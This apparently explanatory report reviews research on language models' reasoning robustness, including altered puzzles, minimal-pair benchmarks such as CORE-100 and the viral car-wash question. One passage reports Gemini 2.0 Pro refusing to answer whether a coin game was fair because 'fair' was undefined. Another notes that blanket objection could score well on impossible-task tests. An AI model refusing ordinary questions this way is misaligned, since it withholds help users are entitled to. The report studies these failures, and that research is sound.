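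The versions differ in word order as well as numbers, since two mention the brothers first and two the sisters. Word order may contribute to the difference between versions 3 and 4, but success rates also varied widely on a related problem that kept the order fixed. On a harder problem about circles of colleagues, where only one number changed, OpenAI's o1-preview solved one version less than 60% of the time and another more than 80%. With 30 answers per version, the minimum in the study, a gap of about 20 points could still be due to chance.

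### What the control questions rule out

A model might fail because it misreads the numbers, misunderstands family relations or can't add. Nezhurina and colleagues tested these possibilities by keeping the sentence about Alice's siblings and changing the question.

| Question | Answer | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | N | Understanding that sisters share their brothers |
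| How many siblings does Alice have? | N + M | Adding the two numbers |
| How many girls are there in total? | M + 1 | Counting Alice as a girl and adding her |
| How many sisters does Alice's brother have? (original) | M + 1 | Counting Alice among her brother's sisters |

The researchers chose numbers that kept the correct answers at 7, 3, 5 and 2, and asked each version 60 times. Models that had almost always failed the original question did well on all three controls, and the large differences between versions mostly disappeared.

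The question about girls is the most useful control because it needs the same sum as the original. A model that answers it correctly can read the numbers, recognise that Alice is a girl and add one. The original also requires the model to work from the brother's point of view, and the wrong answers are consistent with models failing at this step. On the versions that models usually failed, the most common answer was M, which leaves Alice out, so taking the most common of many answers would not have corrected the error.

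The controls do not explain why a model counts Alice in one version and leaves her out in another. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that models fail to recognise that the versions share a structure. Another possibility is that the original question is close to the limit of what these models can do, so small details of the text determine whether they get it right. The controls can't rule this out, because the researchers designed them to be easier than the original.

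### Exposure to the puzzle

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, solved all four versions almost every time. It did much worse on a similar problem that the researchers had not yet published. In one version of that problem, Alice has 3 sisters and a brother, Bob, who has 6 brothers, and the question is how many brothers Alice has. The answer is 7, again one more than a number in the text, because Alice's brothers are Bob and his 6 brothers.

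Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that Claude's training data included the published problem. To test whether this could produce such a pattern, they trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on examples of the original problem. Its success rate rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions, but it still did poorly on the problem with Alice and Bob. Exposure can therefore produce the pattern, but the experiment doesn't show that it did so in Claude's case. Claude was released only about a month after the problem was published, which left little time for the problem to enter the training data.

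To reduce the risk that the models had already seen the problems, the researchers tested reasoning models on newer variants. One replaces brothers and sisters with male and female friends and states that everyone mentioned is friends with everyone else. Reasoning models clearly did better than conventional ones, but DeepSeek-R1 averaged only 58.8% on this problem and o1-mini 52.9%. On MATH-500, a set of much harder competition problems, the same two models scored 97.3% and 90.0%. Most of the reasoning models' scores also varied widely between versions of the problem, although o1-preview was much steadier and averaged above 70%. The paper calls o3-mini's variation strong in one place and weak in another.

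These results show that a high score on difficult mathematics doesn't guarantee success on an easy puzzle. They provide little evidence of how often such failures occur elsewhere, because they come from one small family of puzzles whose answers nearly all take the form M + 1. Nezhurina and colleagues name this lack of variety as a key limitation.

### Familiar puzzles with an altered condition

Every version of the Alice problem can be solved the same way. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead altered familiar puzzles so that the usual method no longer works. Their benchmark, RoR-Bench, has 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs of image problems, all in Chinese. Seventeen people collected the originals from sources such as online brain teasers and children's puzzle books, then altered a key condition in each by changing as few words as possible.

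In one pair of puzzles, a boat travels at 15 km/h in still water, and the river flows at 3 km/h. In the original, the boat sails downstream for 8 hours, and the question is how long the return takes. Its speed downstream is 15 + 3 = 18 km/h, so it covers 144 km. It returns at 15 − 3 = 12 km/h, which takes 12 hours. In the altered version, the boat drifts downstream for 8 hours. It drifts at the river's speed of 3 km/h and covers 24 km, so the return takes 2 hours. OpenAI's o1 answered 12 hours to both.

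The altered boat problem is no harder to calculate than the original and has a definite answer. In the researchers' English translation, o1 also failed when the boat was "floating", but solved the problem when they used both words together, which drew more attention to the altered condition.

The table shows percent accuracy on the text problems, averaged over five attempts at each. For the last two columns, the researchers added an instruction saying that the problem was correct as written and that the model should follow its literal meaning.

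| Model | Originals | Altered | Originals, with instruction | Altered, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5 | 22.7 | 86.1 | 26.3 |
| o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 | 86.2 | 41.0 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 86.0 | 24.9 | 87.1 | 31.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 81.9 | 20.9 | 44.4 | 31.9 |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9 | 26.6 | 79.0 | 37.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 26.8 | 72.4 | 35.4 |
| GPT-4o | 72.9 | 21.3 | 68.5 | 27.9 |
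| Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.3 | 13.2 | 36.2 | 13.5 |

Across all the models tested, accuracy was 52 points lower on the altered problems. Yan and colleagues did not report how often a model solved both problems in a pair, but the two accuracies imply that o1's robust accuracy was between 16% and 30%, and its conditional failure rate between 65% and 81%. Random variation between attempts explains little of this, because even with five attempts at each altered problem, o1 solved only 43% of them at least once.

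The researchers chose original puzzles that leading models could solve but didn't select the altered versions this way. This widens the gap, and some drop in accuracy was likely whatever the edits did. But selection alone can't easily explain a fall from 86% to 30% on such simple problems.

The image problems provide better evidence that models rely on familiar answers. Many use well-known optical illusions. One shows a pattern of identical shaded diamonds, and the original question is whether the whole pattern seems to get darker from top to bottom, which it does. The altered question is whether each diamond seems to get darker from top to bottom, and the answer is no, because each gets darker from bottom to top.

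GPT-4.5, o1 and GPT-4o scored higher than any other model on the original image problems (87% to 91%) but lower than any other on the altered ones (15% to 18.6%). Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 57.5% and 33.7%. The researchers read the responses and found that the three OpenAI models were much more likely to name the illusion. The scores are consistent with models recognising an illusion and giving its usual answer, which would help with the originals and hurt with the altered problems, whereas general ability should help with both.

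### Altered problems that look like mistakes

In another RoR-Bench problem, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h. They meet after 300/130 hours, or about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, the cars drive away from each other, but the question is still how many hours they will take to meet. The reference answer is that they never will.

People rarely ask when two cars will meet if they know the cars are driving apart. A helpful reader might assume the writer made a mistake and answer as if the cars were driving toward each other. The best response would probably point out the problem and answer both readings, but a model that corrected the question without saying so could still be reasoning well.

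The instruction to read literally was meant to test whether models failed because they took the altered wording for a mistake and corrected it. It raised accuracy on the altered problems by about 5 points on average and by 11 points for o1, which is a fifth of o1's original gap. Some failures may therefore have been attempts to correct the question, but most remained after the instruction ruled out a mistake. A displayed summary of o1's reasoning on the boat problem also doesn't mention "drifting", though it might have if o1 had noticed the word and decided to ignore it. This is weak evidence because such summaries are incomplete.

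The instruction lowered some models' accuracy on the original puzzles. Gemini 2.0 Pro's fell from 81.9% to 44.4%, partly because the model became too strict about wording. When asked whether a coin game was fair, it refused to answer because the question had not defined "fair". Ordinary questions leave a lot unstated, so a model that never fills in missing details would be less useful to most people.

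The instruction also didn't tell models that someone had altered a familiar problem. Yan and colleagues gave a stronger hint by showing models five other altered problems with their solutions. This raised the average score of nine leading models by about 10 points and o1's score to 43.9%. Showing o1 the original problem and its solution, together with the instruction to read literally, raised its score only to 49.4%.

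Thirty-two of the altered text problems have no solution. One asks for the odd ball in a set, but the only balance is inaccurate. Models did especially badly on these problems, with GPT-4.5 recognising 13% as unsolvable and DeepSeek-R1 only 3%. With the instruction and one solved example of the same kind, GPT-4.5 reached 58% but DeepSeek-R1 only 11%. A question normally implies that it has an answer, so these problems can easily look like mistakes. But they account for little of the overall gap. Without them, o1 would have scored about 34% on the altered problems instead of 30%, and DeepSeek-R1 about 28% instead of 23%.

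Some altered problems may have faulty reference answers. In one puzzle, four people must cross a river within 17 minutes using a single swimming ring, which at most two can use at once. Alone, they would take 1, 2, 5 and 10 minutes to swim across, and a pair moves at the speed of its slower member. The usual solution sends the ring back and forth and takes exactly 17 minutes. In the altered version, the three fastest people can swim without the ring, so everyone can cross in 10 minutes. Yan and colleagues say o1 was tricked because it still sent the ring back. But the altered puzzle only requires everyone to cross within 17 minutes, and the usual solution still meets that limit.

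It is hard to know how many pairs have this problem. At least one moderator checked each pair, but GPT-4o marked the answers and was instructed to always accept the reference answer as correct. The researchers found this instruction necessary because GPT-4o otherwise disputed the puzzle itself. A response could therefore be marked wrong for sensibly questioning a puzzle or giving another valid solution.

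Yan and colleagues conclude that models recite known solutions instead of reasoning. The results on the boat problem and the illusions fit this explanation well, but the researchers don't report how often a wrong answer to an altered problem was the correct answer to the original, which would test it more directly. They also didn't test people, who often fall for brain teasers in the same way. Someone who gives the usual answer to the boat problem has probably read it too quickly, and few would conclude that the person can't reason.

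### Harder problems and borrowed methods

A problem that needs a new method may also be harder. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of changing a problem from the effect of making its original solution method fail. They took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of American school competition problems. Twelve doctoral students with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote two altered versions of each problem, one that the original method still solves and one that it doesn't. Both versions stay close to the original wording but have a different answer from the original.

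In one original puzzle, ten people sit at a round table and someone chooses three of them at random. The task is to find the probability that the three sit next to each other. There are 120 possible groups of three, and 10 of them consist of neighbours, so the probability is 10/120 = 1/12. In the altered version where this method no longer works, the three people give presentations in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. There are now 720 ordered choices. In each of the 10 groups of neighbours, the person in the middle must present second, which leaves 2 possible orders, so the probability is 20/720 = 1/36.

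The table shows accuracy in percent for six of the 18 models tested.

| Model | Originals | Same method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

When the changed problem could still be solved by the same method, the three reasoning models at the top of the table lost almost nothing and the other three lost 5 or 6 points. All six lost much more when the change required a new method. Unfamiliarity alone therefore lowered accuracy only slightly.

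Huang and colleagues told the annotators to make the new problems require deeper understanding and more difficult techniques, so the larger falls in accuracy don't show that models were reciting. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025), a later paper on altered mathematics problems, also notes that these edits add some complexity. Without scores from people or some other measure of difficulty, we can't tell whether models failed because the mathematics was harder or because they kept using the old method.

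Extra difficulty is a much weaker explanation for the results on RoR-Bench. GPT-4o lost 52 points on its altered children's puzzles but only 28 on competition problems that experts had made harder, although its base accuracy was similar on both tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 47 points on the puzzles and 26 on the competition problems. Much of the fall on the puzzles must therefore have a cause other than mathematical difficulty. Recitation could be the cause, but apparent mistakes in the questions, faulty reference answers and the selection of easy originals may each contribute. The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so current systems may not show falls of the same size.

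MATH-Perturb also allows a direct check for memorised problems, because it draws on both the training and test sets of MATH. MetaMath-13B, a small mathematics model, solved 32.3% of the originals from the training set but only 7.3% of their same-method versions. On problems from the test set, it solved 5.2% of the originals and 7.8% of the same-method versions. It had evidently learned many of the training problems without learning to solve similar ones.

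If memorised originals caused the fall in accuracy on problems that needed a new method, accuracy should fall more on the training set than on the test set. The strongest models don't show this pattern. Accuracy fell 15 points on the training set and 17 on the test set for o1-mini, and 24 and 28 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o did lose more on the training set, 31 points against 23. This check is imperfect because the test problems are also public, so models may have seen both sets.

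Models can also reuse a familiar method without remembering a particular problem. Huang and colleagues examined problems where a model solved an easier version but failed the one that needed a new method. After reading 20 errors, they attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation, which included ignoring a changed condition and applying a familiar technique that no longer worked. For o1-mini, that would be about 8 points of accuracy, or half of its 16.5-point fall between the two kinds of altered problem. With only 20 errors, o1-mini's true share could be between about a fifth and three-fifths.

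Exact repetition of the old answer was less common. For 15 of the 18 models, it made up less than 10% of the errors on problems that needed a new method. On the round-table problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right in 10 of 20 attempts. In 3 of the 10 failures, it overlooked the order of the presenters, which reduced the new condition to the old one, and answered 1/12. A single answer would therefore have been poor evidence of whether the model could solve the problem.

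Huang and colleagues also showed models the original problem and its solution before asking the altered one. This helped nearly every model when the method stayed the same. When the method had to change, the example corrected many errors but also introduced new ones, and most models gained less than 5 points overall. The new errors suggest that a worked solution can cause a model to fail a problem it would otherwise have solved. Some answers would have changed even without the example, as Claude's did on the round-table problem, so measuring how many errors the example caused would require a no-edit control.

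## The car-wash question and its matched pairs

On 15 February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, reports that all four told him to walk, which would have left the car at home.

The question soon went viral. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes one chatbot's answer that starting the car and finding a parking spot would take longer than the walk. The AI company Opper put the question to 53 models. According to a summary on daily.dev, 11 of them correctly chose driving on a single attempt, and only 5 chose it on all ten attempts. Many people get it wrong too. In Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, 71.5% of 10,000 people chose driving when they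 had to pick between driving and walking.

As with the question about Maya's eggs, a model could get this one right without working it out, because it favours driving for any trip or has learned the answer from the online discussion. If the errand is instead to buy a gift card at the car wash, the car isn't needed and walking is the better choice.

Li and colleagues used this pair in their first test set, the Heuristic Override Benchmark. Of its 500 prompts, 142 have a hidden condition, such as the need to bring the car, and 141 are rewrites without it. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the five models that passed Opper's test every time, answered correctly 88.9% of the time with the condition and 63.0% without it.

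The rewrites changed more than the condition, though. In the car-wash pair, one version mentions a road trip the next day and the other a friend's birthday. When Li and colleagues later audited 100 of these pairs, the two versions differed in length by 10 words on average. Only 4 pairs met their new standard for a minimal edit, which allows a difference of at most two words and requires nearly all the text to match. Any of the changes in the other rewrites could have caused a model to fail. Li and colleagues therefore kept the 500 prompts only as a broad survey and built a stricter set, CORE-100.

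### One hundred minimal edits

One CORE-100 scenario involves a couch, which is too heavy to carry on foot even over a short distance. Replacing the couch with a lamp removes this hidden condition, so walking becomes the sensible choice. Every scenario offers a convenient action that fails if the hidden condition holds, and a less convenient "cautious action", such as driving, that satisfies the condition.

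The set has 100 scenarios with five kinds of hidden condition. An object may have to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash. The chosen means may be unable to do the job, as with the couch. Some other fact may rule the action out, such as a flat tyre on the car one plans to drive. The place may not offer the service. Finally, the action may depend on a required step or on opening hours. The two versions of a scenario differ in length by a quarter of a word on average and by two words at most.

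Li and colleagues hired 22 trained annotators to decide which answers were correct. None of them had helped write the paper, unlike the people who checked the contrast sets in 2020. Five annotators answered each version, and nobody saw two versions of the same scenario within a round of ratings. A scenario stayed in the set only if at least four of five annotators chose the cautious action when the condition was present and at least four of five chose the convenient one when it was absent. Two auditors then compared the versions side by side and had to agree that only the intended fact had changed.

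Li and colleagues needed 141 candidates to find 100 that passed. They excluded some because the condition was debatable. For instance, many jewellery shops replace watch batteries, and household bleach can chlorinate a pool. Fifteen others, including the car-wash scenario from the earlier set, failed the ratings even after a rewrite. Opper's poll suggests one possible reason the car-wash scenario failed. If each of five raters had a 71.5% chance of choosing driving, at least four would choose it only about 56% of the time.

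The researchers preregistered the study, freezing their analysis plan and its code on 10 July 2026, before they collected the results. They later logged five amendments with reasons. One lowered the required naturalness score from 4 to 3 on a five-point scale, and another cut the number of auditors from five to two but required them to agree. Seventeen of the final scenarios had appeared in a pilot, so the researchers checked that leaving them out did not change the main finding.

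Claude, Anthropic's model, drafted the scenario texts, and two of the ten models tested were Claude models. They came fourth and sixth on the paired score, so the drafting gave them no obvious advantage. All the scenarios are in English. Each model answered every version seven times, choosing one of the two actions each time, with no other instructions.

### Selectivity and the overstatement

Let A be the share of answers that choose the cautious action when the condition is present, and R the share that choose it when the condition is absent. A is the accuracy that a test like the original car-wash question would report. R is the rate of over-application, because there the cautious action is the wrong choice. Li and colleagues define selectivity as the difference:

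selectivity = A − R

A model that always gives the same answer, whether "drive" or "walk", has a selectivity of 0. A perfect model has a selectivity of 1.

They also average the accuracies on the two versions. Accuracy without the condition is 1 − R, so

balanced accuracy = (A + 1 − R) / 2 = (1 + selectivity) / 2

A test that used only the versions with the condition would report A instead. The difference between A and balanced accuracy is the overstatement:

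overstatement = A − (A + 1 − R) / 2 = (R − (1 − A)) / 2

The overstatement is half the difference between the rate at which the model over-applies the condition and the rate at which it misses it, which is 1 − A. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition, so A was 1.00, but it chose the cautious action in 18.4% of its answers when the condition was absent. The overstatement is therefore (0.184 − 0) / 2, or about 0.09, and the model's balanced accuracy is about 0.91.

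A model can be unreliable even when its overstatement is zero. If it misses the condition in 30% of scenarios and over-applies it in 30%, its accuracy is 70% on either version, so the overstatement is zero. But it might get both versions right in only 40% of scenarios.

Balanced accuracy also differs from robust accuracy, because a model that gets only one version of a scenario right still earns half the credit for it. Robust accuracy counts only the scenarios that a model gets right in both versions. Li and colleagues report these, judging each version by the most common of the model's seven answers. The table gives accuracy in percent in its first three columns and numbers of scenarios in the last three.

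| Model | Condition present | Condition removed | Balanced accuracy | Both versions right | Cautious both times | Convenient both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3 | 88.3 | 93.8 | 88 | 12 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4 | 87.9 | 92.2 | 84 | 13 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3 | 83.3 | 91.3 | 82 | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 81.6 | 90.8 | 81 | 19 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98.7 | 80.8 | 89.8 | 80 | 19 | 1 |
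| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 71 | 23 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.1 | 75.1 | 82.6 | 64 | 26 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.4 | 76.3 | 81.9 | 66 | 19 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6 | 69.4 | 80.5 | 63 | 29 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4 | 60.6 | 70.5 | 41 | 39 | 19 |
| Human raters | 96.5 | 90.2 | 93.4 | – | – | – |

(Llama got both versions of one further scenario wrong, and GPT-OSS-120B had no stable answer to one.)

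Opus 4.6 got both versions right in 81 of the 100 scenarios and over-applied the condition in the other 19. Its robust accuracy is therefore 81%, about 10 points below its balanced accuracy. Llama's robust accuracy is 41%, almost 30 points below its balanced accuracy. Llama gave the same answer to both versions of 58 scenarios, although the correct answers were always opposite.

Selectivity turns out to be a much better guide to robust accuracy. With the condition present, a model chooses the cautious action in the scenarios it gets completely right and in those where it is cautious both times. With the condition absent, it does so in the scenarios where it is cautious both times and in those it gets completely wrong. When we subtract one from the other, the scenarios where it is cautious both times cancel out:

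selectivity = share with both versions right − share with both versions wrong

These models almost never got both versions wrong, so the two numbers nearly agree. Selectivity is 81.6% for Opus 4.6 and 41.0% for Llama. Because double errors were so rare, robust accuracy was also at or very near its lower limit for every model, as the 2021 Winograd score was. To get both versions wrong, a model would have to recommend driving when walking is correct and vice versa, and few ways of answering would produce that pattern.

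Chance explains very little of Opus 4.6's loss. In the 81 scenarios it got right, all seven answers to both versions were correct. In the other 19, its percentages imply that it chose the cautious action in about 97% of its answers to the version without the condition.

### The human reference

All ten models did 9 to 22 points better when the condition was present than when it was absent. The raters did 6 points better, so part of the models' loss comes from the edited versions being harder to judge. The raters also found those versions somewhat less natural. Opus 4.6 lost 18 points and GPT-5.4 lost 22, far more than this difficulty would explain if the wording was about as hard for the models as for people.

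The human scores are biased upward because the same ratings determined which scenarios were kept. A scenario was kept only if at least four of five raters gave the intended answer to each version, so the raters could not score below 80% on either version, while the models' scores had no such minimum. Li and colleagues say that a fair comparison would need a new group of people to answer the finished set. Even with this advantage, the raters had slightly lower balanced accuracy than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

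There is also no human score for complete pairs, because no rater saw more than one version of the same scenario. This kept raters from noticing what the edit had changed. Their percentages show how well a group of people can distinguish the versions, but not how often one person would answer both correctly.

Scoring in pairs changes the ranking. Opus 4.6 has the highest accuracy with the condition present but only the fourth-highest balanced accuracy. GPT-5.4 drops two places, to ninth, while DeepSeek R1 climbs three places, to second. With only 100 scenarios, chance could account for many of these changes, since neighbouring models are often a point or two apart. The overstatement itself is better supported, since it ranges from about 4 to 11 points across the ten models and remains positive for all of them without the pilot scenarios.

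The two kinds of error also differ in their consequences. Someone who walks to the car wash cannot wash the car, while someone who drives there to buy a gift card still gets the card. For many everyday questions, a model that leans towards the cautious action would therefore do less harm than one that leans the other way, but balanced accuracy counts the errors equally. Unneeded caution can still be expensive, as when someone pays for a van to move a lamp. The 19 failures of Opus 4.6 show that it often doesn't adjust its advice to the facts, but they don't show that the advice would have stopped anyone from reaching their goal.

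### Where the car has to be

Over-application was about equally common for all five kinds of condition, but the models mostly missed conditions of one kind. When an object had to be at the destination, they chose the cautious action only 73% of the time on average, compared with 92% when the means could not do the job and over 99% for the other three kinds. In one such scenario, which asks whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on one's car, the models said "drive" 46% of the time on average.

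GPT-5.4 illustrates how a total can hide this. It was 91.6% accurate with the condition present and was right every time on four of the five kinds. Nearly all its errors fell on the 16 scenarios about an object's presence, where it was right 47% of the time. Llama 4 Scout was right 28% of the time on these scenarios, while Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were always right. This comparison was exploratory, not part of the preregistered tests, and covered only 16 scenarios. But the same kind of condition was also the hardest in the earlier set of 500 prompts.

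The models usually answered correctly when the question stated the condition. A third version of each scenario adds a clause that states it, for instance that the couch is far too heavy to carry. With this clause, Llama's accuracy rose from 80% to 97%, and GPT-OSS-120B's from 87% to 98%. A fourth version adds a clause of similar length that does not state the condition. It changed accuracy by at most about 2 points, so the improvement in the third version came from the condition itself. These models seem to contain the information that a heavy couch needs a vehicle, but they do not always use it when the question leaves out the couch's weight.

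To find out what drives the answer to the car-wash question, Li and colleagues varied the distance. They used seven models with open weights, which allow a researcher to read off how probable the model considers each answer. For each of 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, they calculated

score = log(probability of "walk" / probability of "drive")

using the natural logarithm. A positive score favours walking. They repeated this for a trip to a coffee shop, where the best answer really does depend on the distance. At a car wash it doesn't, so a model that understood the task would favour driving at every distance.

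In all seven models, the preference depended on distance. At 10 metres, Qwen3.5-27B scored 6.1 for the coffee shop, which makes walking about 450 times as probable as driving, and 2.4 for the car wash, or about 11 to 1. The preference for walking faded as the distance grew, and the model favoured driving by 1 kilometre for the car wash and by 3 kilometres for the coffee shop. The errand influenced the answer only by changing the distance at which the model switched. The curves for a petrol station and a tyre shop were similar. Across all 21 combinations of model and place, the correlation with the coffee-shop curve was at least 0.80.

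GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models to get the car-wash question right, and it did so in all six phrasings. Yet its curve also followed the one for coffee, with a correlation of 0.92. Its preference for walking was weak to begin with, about 2.5 to 1 for a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a small effect from the errand was enough to change its answer to driving. On CORE-100, the same model missed about half of the conditions about an object's presence, so judging it by the viral question alone would have overstated its reliability on such conditions.

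These scores describe the models' first inclination, since the researchers read the probabilities without letting the models reason in writing. Li and colleagues also tried to compare the influence of the distance and the errand by deleting or replacing each phrase. Distance usually mattered more, but its effect ranged from half to 38 times that of the errand, depending on the model and the replacement. They treat the result as only a rough ranking.

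Distance does not always determine which option a model chooses. In a further experiment, the task was to carry a heavy purchase home, and four of six models chose the sensible option at every distance from 50 metres to 50 kilometres. Their scores still varied with distance, but the weight of the object kept distance from changing their choice. Five of the six also rejected a cheaper venue at every price when it could not provide the required service.

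### Prompts that seemed to help

Several researchers have tried to correct the mistake with better instructions. Jo tested several prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, asking the car-wash question 20 times with each. Without instructions, the model never answered "drive". When Jo told it to work through the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering, it answered "drive" 17 times (85%). When Jo instead gave it information about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway, it answered "drive" only 30% of the time. Jo attributes the difference to the "task" step, which makes the model write down the purpose of the trip before recommending anything.

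The correction mostly failed when the four steps were part of a longer prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) tested the same steps on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the steps alone, the model answered correctly 100 times out of 100. With the steps inside the instructions of an interview-coaching product, which ran to more than 60 lines, it answered correctly 0 times out of 20 for one user profile and 6 out of 20 for another. Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer first and reason afterwards. One response recommended walking, then correctly explained that the car had to be there. The follow-up did not test Sonnet 4.6 without the four steps, so the model might also have answered correctly without them.

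Both studies used only the question whose correct answer is "drive" and included no version that removes the condition. A prompt that made the model always recommend driving would therefore have scored just as well.

The earlier set of 500 prompts contained such versions, but the overall score was misleading in a different way. Li and colleagues asked models to list the conditions necessary for the goal before answering, and counted a prompt as correct only if all ten answers were right. Llama 4 Scout's score rose from 51.2% to 57.8%, but the entire gain came from prompts where the condition was absent, on which its score rose from 28.4% to 58.2%. On prompts where the condition was present, which the instruction was meant to help with, its score fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds, by 11 and 12 points.

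On CORE-100 that improvement disappeared. Li and colleagues tested three instructions on four models: to think step by step, to list the necessary conditions, and to break the goal into the steps or resources it requires. Selectivity fell in 6 of the 12 combinations. After they corrected for 12 tests, only one change was statistically significant, a gain of 4.1 points for DeepSeek R1 when it broke down the goal. When GPT-5.4 listed the conditions, its accuracy with the condition present rose by only 0.4 points, while its over-application rose by 4.9 points. The two sets differ in their pairs, answer format and scoring, so the researchers do not say which difference eliminated GPT-5.4's gain.

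A fourth instruction asked models to imagine that the most prominent object or place in the question was unavailable. DeepSeek R1's accuracy with the condition present fell by only 0.3 points, but its over-application rose by 31 points and its selectivity dropped from 0.84 to about 0.53. A tester who used only the original versions would have concluded that the instruction made no difference. Li and colleagues excluded this instruction from their main comparison because it reveals the contrast that the test measures.

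The result applies to these instructions as worded, on four models. The models used their default amount of reasoning, and the study did not test whether longer reasoning would help.

### A grader that enforced the missing condition

Each CORE-100 question has two fixed options, so a simple program can read off which one the model chose. The earlier set allowed free-form answers and needed a language model to mark them. To test how such a grader handles pairs, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mark 480 CORE-100 answers whose correct marks they already knew.

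Given only the question, the correct answer and the response, the grader marked all 480 responses correctly. In a second run, the researchers also gave it a description of what the scenario was testing, such as that a drive-through requires a vehicle. They used the same description for every version of the scenario, as a tester might to save work. The grader still marked all 360 responses correctly where the condition was present. Where the condition was absent, 96 of the 120 responses were correct, and the grader marked 95 of those wrong.

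With that description, any model would have appeared to over-apply the condition nearly every time, and its robust accuracy would have been close to zero. The error would be easy to miss, because the marks on the original questions are perfect and a tester looking for brittle reasoning would expect low scores on the edited ones. The grader for the 500 prompts did not receive this faulty description, since it was told when the condition was gone. Even so, people who marked a sample of the same answers agreed with the grader less often on prompts without the condition (75% and 87% of the time) than on the others (89% to 97%).

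The two fixed options avoid this problem, but a model's vote can differ from the advice in its full answer. In another Opper poll, Claude Opus 4.7 voted for walking and began to defend that choice, then wrote that the car had to be at the car wash and concluded that one must drive. The vote counts as a failure, although a user who read to the end would have received the right advice. A free answer can also include an explanation of what the choice depends on or a question about the purpose of the trip. The CORE-100 scores measure which option a model picks when pressed to pick one, and its advice in an ordinary conversation could be better or worse.

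### Impossible tasks without a feasible version

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied the same weakness on a larger scale in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* Their benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 questions in Chinese, each built around something impossible but with numbers that make it look like a calculation problem. In one, a worker must move 300 kilograms of sand over 120 metres using an open funnel. The question gives the size of each load, the walking speed and the price per trip, and asks how many trips are needed. A correct response says that the sand would run out of the funnel and offers no plan. In another question, a shopper wants to pay at a supermarket with tokens from an amusement park.

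Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, answering 54.8% of the questions correctly. Eight models scored below 30%. Wu and colleagues attribute the errors to salience bias, a tendency to focus on prominent details such as prices and distances and overlook what the task requires.

The low scores partly reflect how Wu and colleagues chose the questions. A question entered the benchmark only if a strong model failed it, and then failed it again in most of five repeats. The four models used as filters were all among the 12 later tested. The researchers say that they designed SaliTrap to expose weaknesses and that it does not estimate how often these occur in everyday use. They also did not test people, and someone who met the sand question in a workbook might well do the sum. A language model, not a person, judged whether the questions sounded natural.

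Every question in SaliTrap is impossible, so a model could score very well by objecting to every request and giving a plausible-sounding reason. This matters most for the prompts that Wu and colleagues tried as a remedy. Telling GLM-5.1 to check first whether the tools and materials could do the job raised its score from 25.9% to 57.4%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 13.4% to 42.5%. These gains are much larger than any on CORE-100, but they correspond to A alone. It is unknown how often the same instruction would make the models reject a feasible task. DeepSeek R1's reaction on CORE-100 to imagining that something was unavailable shows that this can happen.

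Wu and colleagues argue that the models already have the necessary knowledge. They took cases in which four models had recognised the impossibility but helped anyway, and asked about the impossible step by itself. The models then answered correctly at least 90% of the time. A high figure was likely because the models had already noticed the problem in these cases. Li and colleagues' added clauses are better evidence for the same idea, because they improved answers in scenarios where models had missed the condition.

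Wu and colleagues also report that GLM-5.1 complies 86% of the time after recognising the trap. But their calculation leaves out the cases in which the model recognised the trap and correctly refused. Based on their figures, including those cases lowers the rate to about 56% for GLM-5.1 and from 53% to about 17% for Claude Opus 4.7.

They also found that models failed more often on questions with more numbers, within each of the four types of impossibility. Those questions may differ in other ways, because the researchers compared different questions instead of adding numbers to the same one. A feasible version would often be easy to write as well. For example, replacing the funnel with a bucket makes the number of trips an ordinary arithmetic problem and leaves the load, distance and price unchanged.

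## Edits that should change nothing: added text, rewording and scrambled format

Unlike replacing the funnel with a bucket, placing a page of gibberish before the question leaves the question and its correct answer unchanged. The gibberish also cannot mislead a careful reader the way five small kiwis might, because it contains nothing that could be relevant to the problem.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested eight language models with such gibberish. They generated 10,000 pseudo-words of three to eight random letters, such as "grfogdm" and "wzkco", and strung them together into ten texts of about 21,000 characters each. They sent the model one of these texts in a separate message before each question. They used 500 questions each from MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions written by experts)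 and SimpleQA (short factual questions), and 190 from GPQA (graduate-level science).

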